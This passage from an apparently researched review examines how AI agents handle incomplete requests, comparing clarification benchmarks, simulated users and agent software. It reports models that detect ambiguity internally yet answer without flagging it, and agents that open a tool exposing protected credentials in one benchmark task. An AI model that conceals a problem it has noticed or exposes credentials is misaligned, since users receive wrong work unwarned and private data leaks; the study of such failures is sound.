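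Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous checkpoints. Agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of the time, those that guessed quickly passed 56.5%, and those that searched at length before guessing passed 51.9%. Asking had an advantage in all nine models. The evidence that long searches are worse than quick guesses is weaker, since agents probably search longest at the hardest checkpoints. The success of quick guesses also shows that this test rules out luck less strictly than HiL-Bench does. The test's accuracy score partly rewards good guesses, so detection F1 better measures whether an agent recognised the problem.

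### Narrowing the possibilities

When several details are missing, the value of a question depends on what the model has already learned. MT-InfoSeek, the test suite from *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tracks that value over a series of questions. It contains 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge, which yield 9,006 tasks with different hidden answers.

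Its main score is *final sufficiency*, which records whether the information the model has gathered leaves only one possible answer. *Final accuracy* records whether the model's answer was right. A model that learned the quarter but not the team would fail on sufficiency even if it happened to write the right report. A model that learned both but added up the sales wrongly would pass on sufficiency and fail on accuracy.

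The researchers measure how much each question in a game of 20 Questions is expected to narrow the possibilities. Suppose the hidden animal is equally likely to be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Asking whether it comes ashore splits the animals two and two, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, a gain of 1 bit. Asking whether it has feathers leaves three animals in three cases out of four, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.75 × log₂ 3 = 1.19 bits, a gain of 0.81. People comparing 200 pairs of questions agreed with the researchers' version of this measure 76.5% of the time.

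Models eliminated most of the possibilities early in the game but had trouble distinguishing the last few similar ones. Models that asked more informative questions generally guessed the object more often. However, when the researchers gave several models the same set of questions and answers, some identified the object more reliably than others. Success at the game therefore also depends on how well a model uses the replies.

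In the logic problems, a poor first question need not matter much. For 12 of 14 models, runs in which only the second question was useful ended with enough information about as often, within five percentage points, as runs that began with a useful question. Persistence mattered more when more facts were missing. The correlation between a model's average number of turns and how often it ended with enough information was 0.19 with one fact missing and 0.66 with three. Models also tended to do better when they asked questions one at a time than when they asked the same number at once, since each answer could guide the next question.

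In medicine, the order of the questions also matters. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* gives the example of a patient with pain in the upper limb. Once the model learns that the pain is worst in the hand, it makes sense to ask whether the fingers change colour in the cold, and then whether a finger clicks when it bends, a sign of trigger finger. Models that asked the necessary questions in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they collected all the same facts.

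MT-InfoSeek treats every question as if it took the same effort and carried the same risk, which the paper lists as a limitation. Asking a patient where it hurts takes a few seconds, while a biopsy is a procedure with some risk. A doctor might reasonably ask three quick questions before ordering a biopsy that would settle the diagnosis, but a score based on how quickly the possibilities narrow would be higher for going straight to the biopsy.

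## Why models answer instead of asking

A low recall score shows that a model left questions unasked, but not why. The possible reasons call for different remedies, and only some are evidence that the model lacks an ability.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model did not notice the gap | Its reasoning treats the request as complete, and it misses the gap even when someone tells it to check |
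| It noticed but was disposed to answer | Its reasoning mentions both teams, or it finds the gap when told to check, but it writes the report without raising the matter |
| It judged that a guess was good enough | It asks more when a wrong guess is likelier or more costly, and loses little on the requests it doesn't query |
| It could not form a useful question | Its questions obtain nothing it needs when it has to ask, but it does better if someone volunteers the missing detail |

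More than one explanation can apply to the same model. A test that records only whether the model asked a question can't distinguish between them, so researchers compare the model's behaviour under different instructions or examine its reasoning.

### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, which labels 575 of them ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. Each model received every question twice, first with an instruction to answer it and then with an instruction to judge whether it was ambiguous. Another model checked whether the responses to the first instruction included a clarifying question.

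Nine of the ten models labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. But no model asked for clarification in more than 4.9% of its answers to them, and seven asked in less than 1%. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it.

The word "recognise" is too strong, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Psychologists have a measure for this situation, called *sensitivity* or d′, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes:

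d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of ambiguous questions that a model labels ambiguous, and *F* is the share of clear questions it labels ambiguous. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that labels at random has a d′ of 0, however often it chooses "ambiguous". The table applies the formula to five of the models.

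| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | d′ | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.65 | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 0.63 | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.55 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 0.04 | 1.9% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 are almost equally sensitive to ambiguity. GPT-4o seems far better at spotting it only because it labels questions ambiguous much more readily. Even GPT-4.1, the most sensitive of the ten models, did only about as well as someone who can pick the ambiguous question out of a pair two-thirds of the time.

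The instructions may have widened the gap too. The judging prompt defined a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, times or contexts, which covers many ordinary questions, while the other condition told models to answer. Still, GPT-4o called most of the questions ambiguous and asked for clarification on almost none of them, which is evidence of a disposition to answer even though its labels were poor. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it did so for 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones, so its requests for clarification didn't track ambiguity.

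All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the closest tests of newer models use different tasks. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models follow instructions to place pieces, and some instructions could refer to more than one piece. With text input, GPT-4.1 asked a question in 1.6% of turns, GPT-5 in 23.8% and GPT-5.5 in 8.8%, so the rate did not rise steadily with newer models. All three asked more when they were less certain which piece the user meant, as expected if they were weighing whether a guess was good enough. However, the relation was weak, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show that they directed their questions at the ambiguous pieces.

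### Noticing a gap without raising it

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, looked for signs of noticing in the reasoning of five agents, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent had to build a statistical model from a set of data, and the researchers created two kinds of gap:

- In 51 tasks, they renamed the column the agent had to predict and added a decoy column with a matching spread of values. A request to "predict value" could then mean either val_1 or val_2.
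- In 61 tasks, they removed the explanation of how they would score the predictions, so the agent didn't know, for example, whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

The agents had nobody to ask at first, but they could mention the problem in their final answer. When there were two possible columns, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning included an explicit mention of the problem in 42% of runs and a hint of it in another 46%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 30% and 28%. When the scoring rule was missing, neither model's reasoning included a mention of the problem in any run.

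The reason models answer instead of asking therefore seems to depend on the kind of gap. When the data had two candidate columns, the models often noticed them but carried on without asking. A missing scoring rule leaves much less to notice, which agrees with the earlier argument that ambiguous information is easier to spot than missing information.

Agents that noticed the problem hardly ever invited a correction. No model did so in more than 4% of its final answers, for instance by saying which column it had assumed and offering to switch. Stoisser and colleagues call these failures silent, which is slightly harsh because GPT-5.4 named the column it had used in another 65% of its answers, and an attentive user could have caught the mistake.

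These results don't fit well with the idea that the models judged a guess good enough. The researchers designed the columns to be equally plausible, and the choice between them greatly affected the score. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.85 when it predicted the intended column and 0.14 when it predicted the other. A sentence inviting the user to correct the choice would have added little to the response.

Written reasoning is imperfect evidence because a model may detect a problem without writing it down. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) examined models' internal activity instead. Before the models had written anything, a simple pattern in that activity separated problems with no valid answer, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, from solvable ones. Yet the models often answered the impossible ones anyway. Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed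 how often they acknowledged that a problem was impossible, whereas random changes did not.

Du and Hu conclude that the models have a usable signal that no answer exists but often fail to act on it. The same might be true of incomplete requests, although these differ from impossible problems because the user can supply what is missing. The manager can easily name the quarter, for example, while no reply could make the cotangent defined.

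### When a model has to ask

Requiring a model to ask removes the disposition to answer and shows whether its questions are any good. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, did this with 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real programs. Each model worked in three settings:

1. It received the complete description of the problem.
2. It received a short summary, without error messages and other details, and did not interact with a user.
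3. It received the summary and had to question a simulated user who knew the full description.

Every model succeeded more often in the third setting than in the second, with a relative increase of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the complete description, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Poor questions explain part of that difference. Llama asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and DeepSeek often asked for technical details that a user wouldn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 usually read the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave.

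*ClarEval* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a user wants code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items, so it took three turns to reach the same point. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID without asking anything, which alone doesn't show whether it had detected another possible meaning.

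In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model either the complete description or the summary and let it choose whether to ask questions. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, and the strongest prompt described them as critical to success. The d′ values here are calculated from the share of incomplete tasks and the share of complete tasks on which a model asked questions.

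| Model and prompt | Asked about incomplete tasks | Asked about complete tasks | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 56% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 82% | 3% | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, neutral | 43% | 46% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 94% | 93% | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any prompt | 0% | 0% | — |

The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly every task, but Llama still couldn't tell complete tasks from incomplete ones. Claude asked more often on incomplete tasks and less often on complete ones. Greater willingness to ask would have increased its questions on both, so the prompt probably led Claude to check the task more carefully. This is good evidence that Claude had not been fully using its ability to tell the two apart.

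Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions when they were optional. When required to ask, it averaged six questions per task and obtained more information than any other model. It could evidently form questions, so when they were optional, it either failed to detect that information was missing or strongly tended to proceed without asking.

These models are old, and the summaries were fairly easy to tell from full descriptions because they were much shorter. The researchers also counted only questions in the first three turns, which penalises a model that explores the code before asking.

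### A separate agent for finding gaps

A model may miss gaps in a request while it is repairing a program. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) divided the work between two agents, one that looks for missing information and one that writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents solved 69.4% of incomplete versions of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

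The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) reports that, in the same study, Claude solved 54.8% of the incomplete tasks when it couldn't ask and 70.4% of the complete ones. The single agent therefore recovered 6.4 of the 15.6 percentage points lost to missing details, and the pair recovered 14.6.

The pair asked about 344 of the 500 tasks (68.8%). On the other 156 it solved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% that Claude solved without being able to ask. These figures imply that on the 344 tasks the pair asked about, it solved 66%, while Claude without questions solved about 44%.

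The pair thus asked mostly when guessing failed, and rarely when it worked. We would expect this pattern from a system that judges when a guess is good enough, although the pair may also have overlooked some missing details that happened not to matter. The blog post says the pair recognised that those 156 tasks were already clear, but every task in the test had details missing.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that dividing the work and ordinary prompting both often miss necessary questions. Its method has the model search widely for possible questions and then filter out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, this method had the best balance of precision and recall on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models could evidently produce useful questions that they missed without this search.

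### Asking, assuming and carrying on

A model that notices a gap in a request can also state an assumption and continue. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. They first studied how three junior researchers reworded their questions when an agent's answer was unsatisfactory. Of 203 rewordings, 176 added information, mainly the scope of the question, precise terminology or preferences about the answer.

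Wen and colleagues then removed these kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. They did not warn the agents in the prompt that anything might be missing. The table shows the range across the three benchmarks when all three kinds were removed.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
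| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in fewer than 2% of runs. It therefore asked mainly about severe gaps.

A lack of awareness isn't always a failure, because some of the shortened questions are complete questions about a broader subject. One original asked about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Nothing in the shortened question suggested a tonsillectomy. *LHAW* would probably have classed it as a new task and discarded it.

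In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers with no sign that the agent had detected a gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have detected only the worst gaps, which would have lowered the scores whatever the agents did next. A fairer comparison would have the same agent answer the same question with and without stating an assumption.

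Whether to assume or ask depends partly on whether the user will read the note. Let *p* be the probability that the assumption is right, *q* the chance that the user catches a wrong one in time, *r* the cost of correcting it and *L* the loss if nobody catches it. The expected loss from stating an assumption is:

(1 − *p*) × (*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *L*)

In the sales example, the model is 70% sure that the manager means the northern team, a report for the wrong team wastes 60 minutes, and a question takes 5. If a correction takes 10 minutes and the manager has a 90% chance of catching a wrong assumption, the expected loss from answering is 0.3 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60), or 4.5 minutes, which is slightly better than asking. If the chance is only 50%, the expected loss rises to 10.5 minutes and the model should ask.

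A model that states an assumption instead of asking needs to make the assumption prominent. Stating an assumption is the better choice when nobody is available to answer, as in a job that runs overnight, but it suits deep research less well. A user may read a long report before discovering that it covers the wrong thing, and then has to reword the question and wait for another report.

### Whether training rewards answering

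Su and Cardie suggest that models fail to point out ambiguity because their training rewards responses that people rate as helpful. Edwards and Schuster say that developers have largely optimised agents to work on their own, and Trinh and colleagues observe that current research rewards solving problems autonomously.

The incentive to answer is clearest when a program marks the final result. Suppose a correct report gets 1 point, a wrong one gets 0, and asking a question ends the attempt with 0. A model that guesses between two equally likely teams scores 0.5 on average, while one that asks scores 0, so training will favour guessing even if the model detects the ambiguity. If a simulated user answers questions and each question deducts 0.1 points, a model that asks once and then reports correctly scores 0.9, which makes asking the better choice.

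This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would require training copies of one model with different rewards and comparing how often they ask questions. The explanation also doesn't distinguish between a model that detects missing information but guesses anyway and one that never checks for it because finding it earned no reward.

Rewarding models for good questions seems to help. Trinh and colleagues trained a small model this way, and it improved even on a kind of task it had not practised. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes a similar reward for questions that help identify what the user wants, rather than questions that only sound polite. These results show that training can change the behaviour, but they don't show that ordinary training causes models to answer instead of asking.

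### Ability or habit

If a model starts asking good questions after a small change to its instructions, it probably failed to ask them before more out of habit than inability. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such change. Before each action, the model rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, separately from its confidence in the action. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the model has to ask a question. This method outperformed existing ones on several benchmarks without further training.

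The *Ambig-DS* experiments show that prompts can help models ask necessary questions, but with limits. Stoisser and colleagues allowed one question before the work began. With a prompt that discouraged needless questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question on 94% of the tasks with two possible columns and on none of the fully specified tasks, so its earlier failure to ask about that kind of gap was almost entirely habit. But under the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring rule. A more permissive prompt produced more of the necessary questions, but also many about style or about things the request already stated.

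Improvement after training is weaker evidence that a model's failure to ask is a habit, because training can create an ability as well as bring out an existing one. The less training a model needs, the more likely it is that most of the ability was already there. Improvements from extra software are also hard to interpret. In Edwards and Schuster's setup, people had decided that something should keep looking for gaps, which a good assistant does without a reminder.

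The main objection to calling the problem a habit is that being capable includes using a skill reliably without being prompted. A manager who forgets to name the quarter doesn't know the request has a gap, so has no reason to tell the model to look for one. An accountant who checked for missing receipts only when a client suggested it would not be competent, even if the checks were thorough.

Defenders of the habit explanation can reply that a developer could add a permanent reminder to ask, so the manager wouldn't have to think of it. That would largely solve the problem for users if one reminder worked for every kind of request, but in *Ambig-DS*, neither of the two prompts made any of the five models ask appropriately about both kinds of gap.

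Google DeepMind distinguishes between what a system can do and what it tends to do. This distinction helps a developer decide what to fix, but a manager who wants to hand over the sales reports needs to know what the model will do with an ordinary request. An evaluator can measure both by running the same tasks twice, once with the product's normal instructions and once with an explicit instruction to check for gaps. If d′ is high only with the explicit instruction, the model can recognise incomplete requests but can't yet be relied on to do so without being told.

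## How the simulated user and the agent software affect results

Besides the instructions, a model's score on a clarification test depends on the agent software, the tool for asking questions and whoever answers them. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 in two kinds of agent software on tasks that required contact with the user. It succeeded on 48.6% of them when it acted by writing code, but on only 27.3% when it called the apps' functions directly. The share of necessary questions it asked differed less, at 69% when writing code and 60% when calling functions. Much of the gap in success therefore probably came from how well each kind of software let the model do the work.

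### Three ways to answer a model's questions

| Who answers | How it works | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form simulated user | A language model plays a person and decides what to say | It volunteers too much, and results vary with the model that plays the part |
| Fixed answers | A program releases a stored answer when a question matches it | It can ignore a good question or reward an irrelevant one |
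| Real people | People talk to the agent themselves | They differ from one another and never repeat a conversation exactly |

HiL-Bench's answering tool is the second type, although it uses a language model to do the matching. Two studies compared free-form simulated users with people on τ-bench, where an agent handles a customer's request by changing database records.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers, with the same agent, in 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave complete information early and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. The researchers also scored how closely each simulator resembled people, from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with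 other people scored 92.7, so ordinary human variation explains only part of the simulators' shortfall.

A simulated user that gives information before the model asks for it is a particular problem for a clarification test. If the simulated manager mentions the northern team while answering a question about file formats, a model that would never have asked about the team gets the detail anyway.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then selected 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five runs with a simulated customer, so the average success rate on these tasks was 50% by design. When people in the United States played the customer, it was 45.2%.

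These averages are close only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with simulated users. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The way the tasks were selected probably exaggerates the first difference, because an agent with a 20% chance of success on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵).

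The agent also did better with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), so the results of a test with real people depend on who takes part. In both studies, participants acted out someone else's request from written instructions, and they may behave differently when they want something for themselves.

### A simulated user with limited knowledge

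AppWorld-UL limits what its simulated user can reveal. It has 516 tasks in nine imitation apps, including email, shopping and music. The agent may need to choose between several readings of the request, report that something is impossible, or get approval for a step. In one task, the user wants to email a friend a note about workouts but has two, one with a plan and one about motivation.

The simulated user receives a short list of questions and answers for each task. Here the list includes a question about which note to attach, and the answer is the note about motivation. A language model matches the agent's question to one on the list, then gives the answer in natural wording. If nothing matches, it tells the agent to decide for itself or ask something else.

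For every task, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that uses the stored answers to reach a correct result, which proves that the task is solvable. In their tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of tasks when it had the answers from the start, 41.8% when it had to ask for them, and 12.8% when the user refused to reveal anything. On tasks with several readings, it still succeeded 24.5% of the time without an answer, presumably often by guessing correctly. To exclude lucky guesses, the benchmark's main score counts a task only if the agent asked every necessary question and completed the task.

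The researchers read 312 of the simulated user's replies and judged only four to be wrong. GPT-5.5's score ranged from 39.2% to 44.5% depending on which model played the user. This 5.3-point range is narrower than the one in τ-bench, but it is wider than the 2.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1, so the benchmark can't reliably rank models that close.

Limiting the user's knowledge also makes the conversation less realistic. A manager could answer a sensible question about the layout of a report, but this simulated user would decline if the layout wasn't on its list. Chen and colleagues don't deduct points for extra questions because their lists can't cover every reasonable one.

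### Fixed answers released by keywords

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) simulates the user with a program instead of a language model. In each of its 662 tasks, an agent must find one suitable product in a catalogue of 3.7 million. Some requirements are in the shopper's request, others are in a profile the agent can open, and the agent can learn the rest only by asking. Each requirement in this last group has a stored answer, which the program releases if the agent's question contains one of seven to ten trigger terms.

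As in HiL-Bench, fixed replies make the test repeatable, but keywords are a crude way to recognise a good question. In one task, the shopper wants a wireless charger with USB connectivity and a rating of at least 3.5 stars, but mentions neither requirement at first. GPT-5.4 asked two questions about the connector, one about the colour and one about whether to choose a stand, and none triggered an answer. The keywords for the USB requirement included "connection", "plug" and "port", but not "connector".

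GPT-5.4's fifth question was whether reviews had to confirm that the charger worked both upright and flat. The simulated user revealed the rating requirement because the question contained the word "reviews", although the question wasn't about ratings. GPT-5.4 never found out about the USB requirement, but it still recommended the right product.

Du and colleagues examined 651 questions clearly aimed at a hidden requirement and found that in 24 cases (3.7%) the requirement was not revealed. This error rate is low, but it doesn't count answers that were revealed in response to questions about something else.

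The models also differed in when and how often they asked questions. In the table, a recommendation is accurate if it is the target product or meets every requirement.

| Model | Questions per task | First question, as share of the run | Requirements met that the shopper reveals only when asked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8 | 6% | 70.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 18% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
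| Kimi K2.6 | 0.5 | 51% | 64.1% | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 68.6% | 57.1% |

Opus asked less than a tenth as many questions as GPT-5.4 but met nearly the same share of the requirements that an agent could learn only by asking. A charger that meets the shopper's other requirements will often have USB and a decent rating anyway, so an agent can satisfy those two without knowing about them. High accuracy on this benchmark is thus weak evidence that a model asks when it should. Opus's low question rate is more informative, because the prompt stated that the shopper's answers contained some of the requirements and that the agent had to consult them.

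### Imitating a particular person

Another approach is to model the simulated user on someone who has already worked with an agent. Replaying that person's messages isn't enough, because another agent may act differently. For example, a developer's complaint that the first agent committed its changes too early makes no sense if the new agent waited.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses 89 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. For each session, language models listed what the developer wanted, what would satisfy them and what had prompted each request. When a new agent replays a session, the simulated user compares the agent's work with this list after every turn and writes the next message in the developer's style.

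To measure the resemblance, Kim and colleagues generated a reply at each point where the real developer had written one. Another model rated how similar the two were in content and style. On a scale from 0 to 100, single replies averaged 53.2, equivalent to about 3.1 out of 5. When the simulator wrote three replies in a row, the average fell to 44.9. The nearest competing simulator scored 51.3 and 40.4. These scores are hard to judge because nobody measured how closely a developer would match their own earlier replies.

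A second test replayed each session with one agent that repeated actions the developer had objected to and another that avoided them. If the simulator is faithful, the second agent should meet more goals with fewer messages. The second agent did better in 66.3% of comparisons, with ties counted as half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Sixteen people also judged replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 changed their ranking of the agents. The imitation was evidently good enough to affect their rankings, but the new rankings weren't necessarily more accurate.

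Basing the simulator on a real session reduced the problem of volunteered information but did not remove it. The simulated developer requested something earlier than the real one had in 33.1% of replays, compared with 77.5% for a simpler simulator that received the same goals and criteria as plain instructions.

The kind of user also affected which model came first. Kim and colleagues ranked five models on 58 of the sessions. GPT-6 Sol led on the 26 with detailed opening requests, and Claude Opus 5.5 led on the 32 with brief ones. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact order is uncertain, but the amount of detail in simulated users' requests could change which model a benchmark favours.

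### The same models in four agent programs

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, has no simulated user, which makes it easier to see what the agent software contributes. Huang and colleagues ran every combination of its 48 tasks, seven versions, five models and four agent programs three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each run gets three yes-or-no results:

- *Completion*: the agent produced the required result and carried out the required steps.
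- *Compliance*: the agent broke none of the rules in the full version, even if its own version left them out.
- *Success*: the run was both complete and compliant.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | — | — |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
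| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, almost all failures occurred because agents didn't complete the task. They completed it as often as before when a constraint was missing, but they broke the rules.

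The models' ranking also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led on the full tasks but came fourth and fifth on the average of the six incomplete versions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came first. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last on the full tasks and first when the goal was missing. This is evidence that execution scores don't predict performance on underspecified tasks. It doesn't show which model interprets requests best, because an agent could succeed only by inferring or guessing what was missing.

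The agent software made a large difference even when the request was complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on 81.3% of the full tasks when run in NanoBot and 35.4% when run in OpenClaw. No program suited every model. On the incomplete versions of the tasks, switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

Models also asked questions more often in NullClaw. On the incomplete versions, 26.6% of runs in NullClaw contained a question, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three programs. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, but GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%).

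NullClaw's question rate was 17.0 points above the average of the other programs on incomplete tasks and 6.3 points above it on full ones. It therefore added some needless questions, but it added more where information was missing. Huang and colleagues don't identify which feature of NullClaw caused the increase. Without NullClaw, question rates varied more between models than between programs, so the evidence that software strongly affects asking comes mainly from this one program. The researchers ran Codex, the fourth program, in its non-interactive mode, which may not reflect how it behaves when a person can reply.

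### Estimating what an answer would have changed

Because *AM-Bench* fails an agent that stops to ask, Huang and colleagues also estimate what an answer would have changed. They replace the result of every run that contains a question:

J_clar = (1 − C)J + CF

*J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't. *C* is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. *F* is the same model's average success rate in the same software on the full version of the task. A run is scored *J* if the agent asked no question and *F* if it did.

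Suppose a model receives the sales request three times with the goal left out. Twice it asks what the manager wants and stops, and once it writes the wrong report. With the full request, it succeeds in two of three runs, so *F* is 2/3. The observed success rate is 0%, but the estimated rate is (2/3 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or 44%.

Counting questions this way changes which program looks best. NullClaw's average on the incomplete versions rises from 19.9% to 36.0%, while Codex's rises from 22.2% to 29.6%. A developer whose users are usually available to answer might choose NullClaw, and one whose agents run overnight might choose Codex. The order of the models stays the same, so counting questions as failures doesn't fully explain why their ranking changed.

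These estimates are probably too high for runs in which the agent asked questions, because they assume that any question gets the agent everything in the full request. Under this assumption, an agent that asked only about the file format would also learn the goal. The formula also assumes that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start, and it does not count any rules the agent broke before asking.

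Results from *LHAW*, where a simulated user did answer, suggest how large the error could be. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 100% of the complete requests and 42% of the incomplete ones. When it could ask questions, it did so in 97% of its attempts. The same formula would then predict a success rate of about 98% (0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × 42), but the actual rate was 74%. The comparison is rough because *LHAW* counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. On the other hand, agents in *AM-Bench* might have asked more often if they had expected a reply, and the estimate can't include questions they never asked.

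### Failing a rule that nobody stated

In *AM-Bench*, all 20 combinations of model and software scored zero when a constraint was missing, although they completed most of the tasks.

One of these tasks is to find three possible times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The full request includes a ban on tools that reveal credentials or protected profiles, and the description of one such tool includes the warning that it "exposes protected credentials and is not needed". In the version without the constraint, both are removed, and the tool is described only as offering "the complete validation packet for this task". The request also includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful".

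An agent that opens the packet has therefore followed an instruction that encouraged it to break a rule it didn't know about. The result is useful as a measure of harm, since the credentials are exposed whether or not anyone warned the agent, and it supports the researchers' advice that users state their restrictions first. But it is poor evidence that the agent has bad judgement. A score of zero for every combination also can't distinguish a careful agent from a careless one.

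Agents should still follow some rules that nobody states. If the sales manager's folder contains a file called "salaries", an assistant writing a revenue report should leave it closed, because the report doesn't need it and the people listed would object. Unstated rules also cover actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending a report to customers. In these cases the agent has reason to suspect a problem before it acts, and it can ask for permission.

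An agent has no reason to avoid opening a file called "regional supplement" if the manager has told it to use anything helpful. A fair test would therefore judge what the agent does after it sees the salaries in the file. A good assistant would stop reading, leave the salaries out of the report and tell the manager. *AM-Bench* gives an agent that does this the same failing mark as one that copies the salaries into the report.

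The version with an ambiguous constraint is somewhat fairer because it keeps a ban on clearly secret material. Compliance in that version was 46.6%. But in the meeting task, its tool descriptions still present the protected material as part of the normal submission process, so an agent may not recognise it as secret until after opening it.

The approval tasks in AppWorld-UL avoid this problem by stating the rule. In one, the user wants to return recent purchases but asks the agent to check with them first if any item is gift-wrapped. An agent that returns a wrapped item without checking has clearly failed, though the task doesn't test whether it would have suspected an unstated rule. *AM-Bench* could test that fairly by removing the ban from the request, keeping the warnings in the tool descriptions and dropping the encouragement to use validation material. An agent that then opened a tool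 marked as unnecessary and full of credentials would have had good reason to stop and ask.

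## Designs that separate interpreting a task from executing it

Comparing a model's results on several matched versions of the same task can show why it wrote a report on the wrong quarter, which the report alone doesn't show.

### Five versions of each task

In a matched design, each model attempts the same tasks under five conditions, with the same files, tools and marking throughout.

| Condition | What the model receives | Can it ask the user? |
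|---|---|---|
| Complete | The full sales request | No |
| Nobody to ask | The request without the quarter or the team | No |
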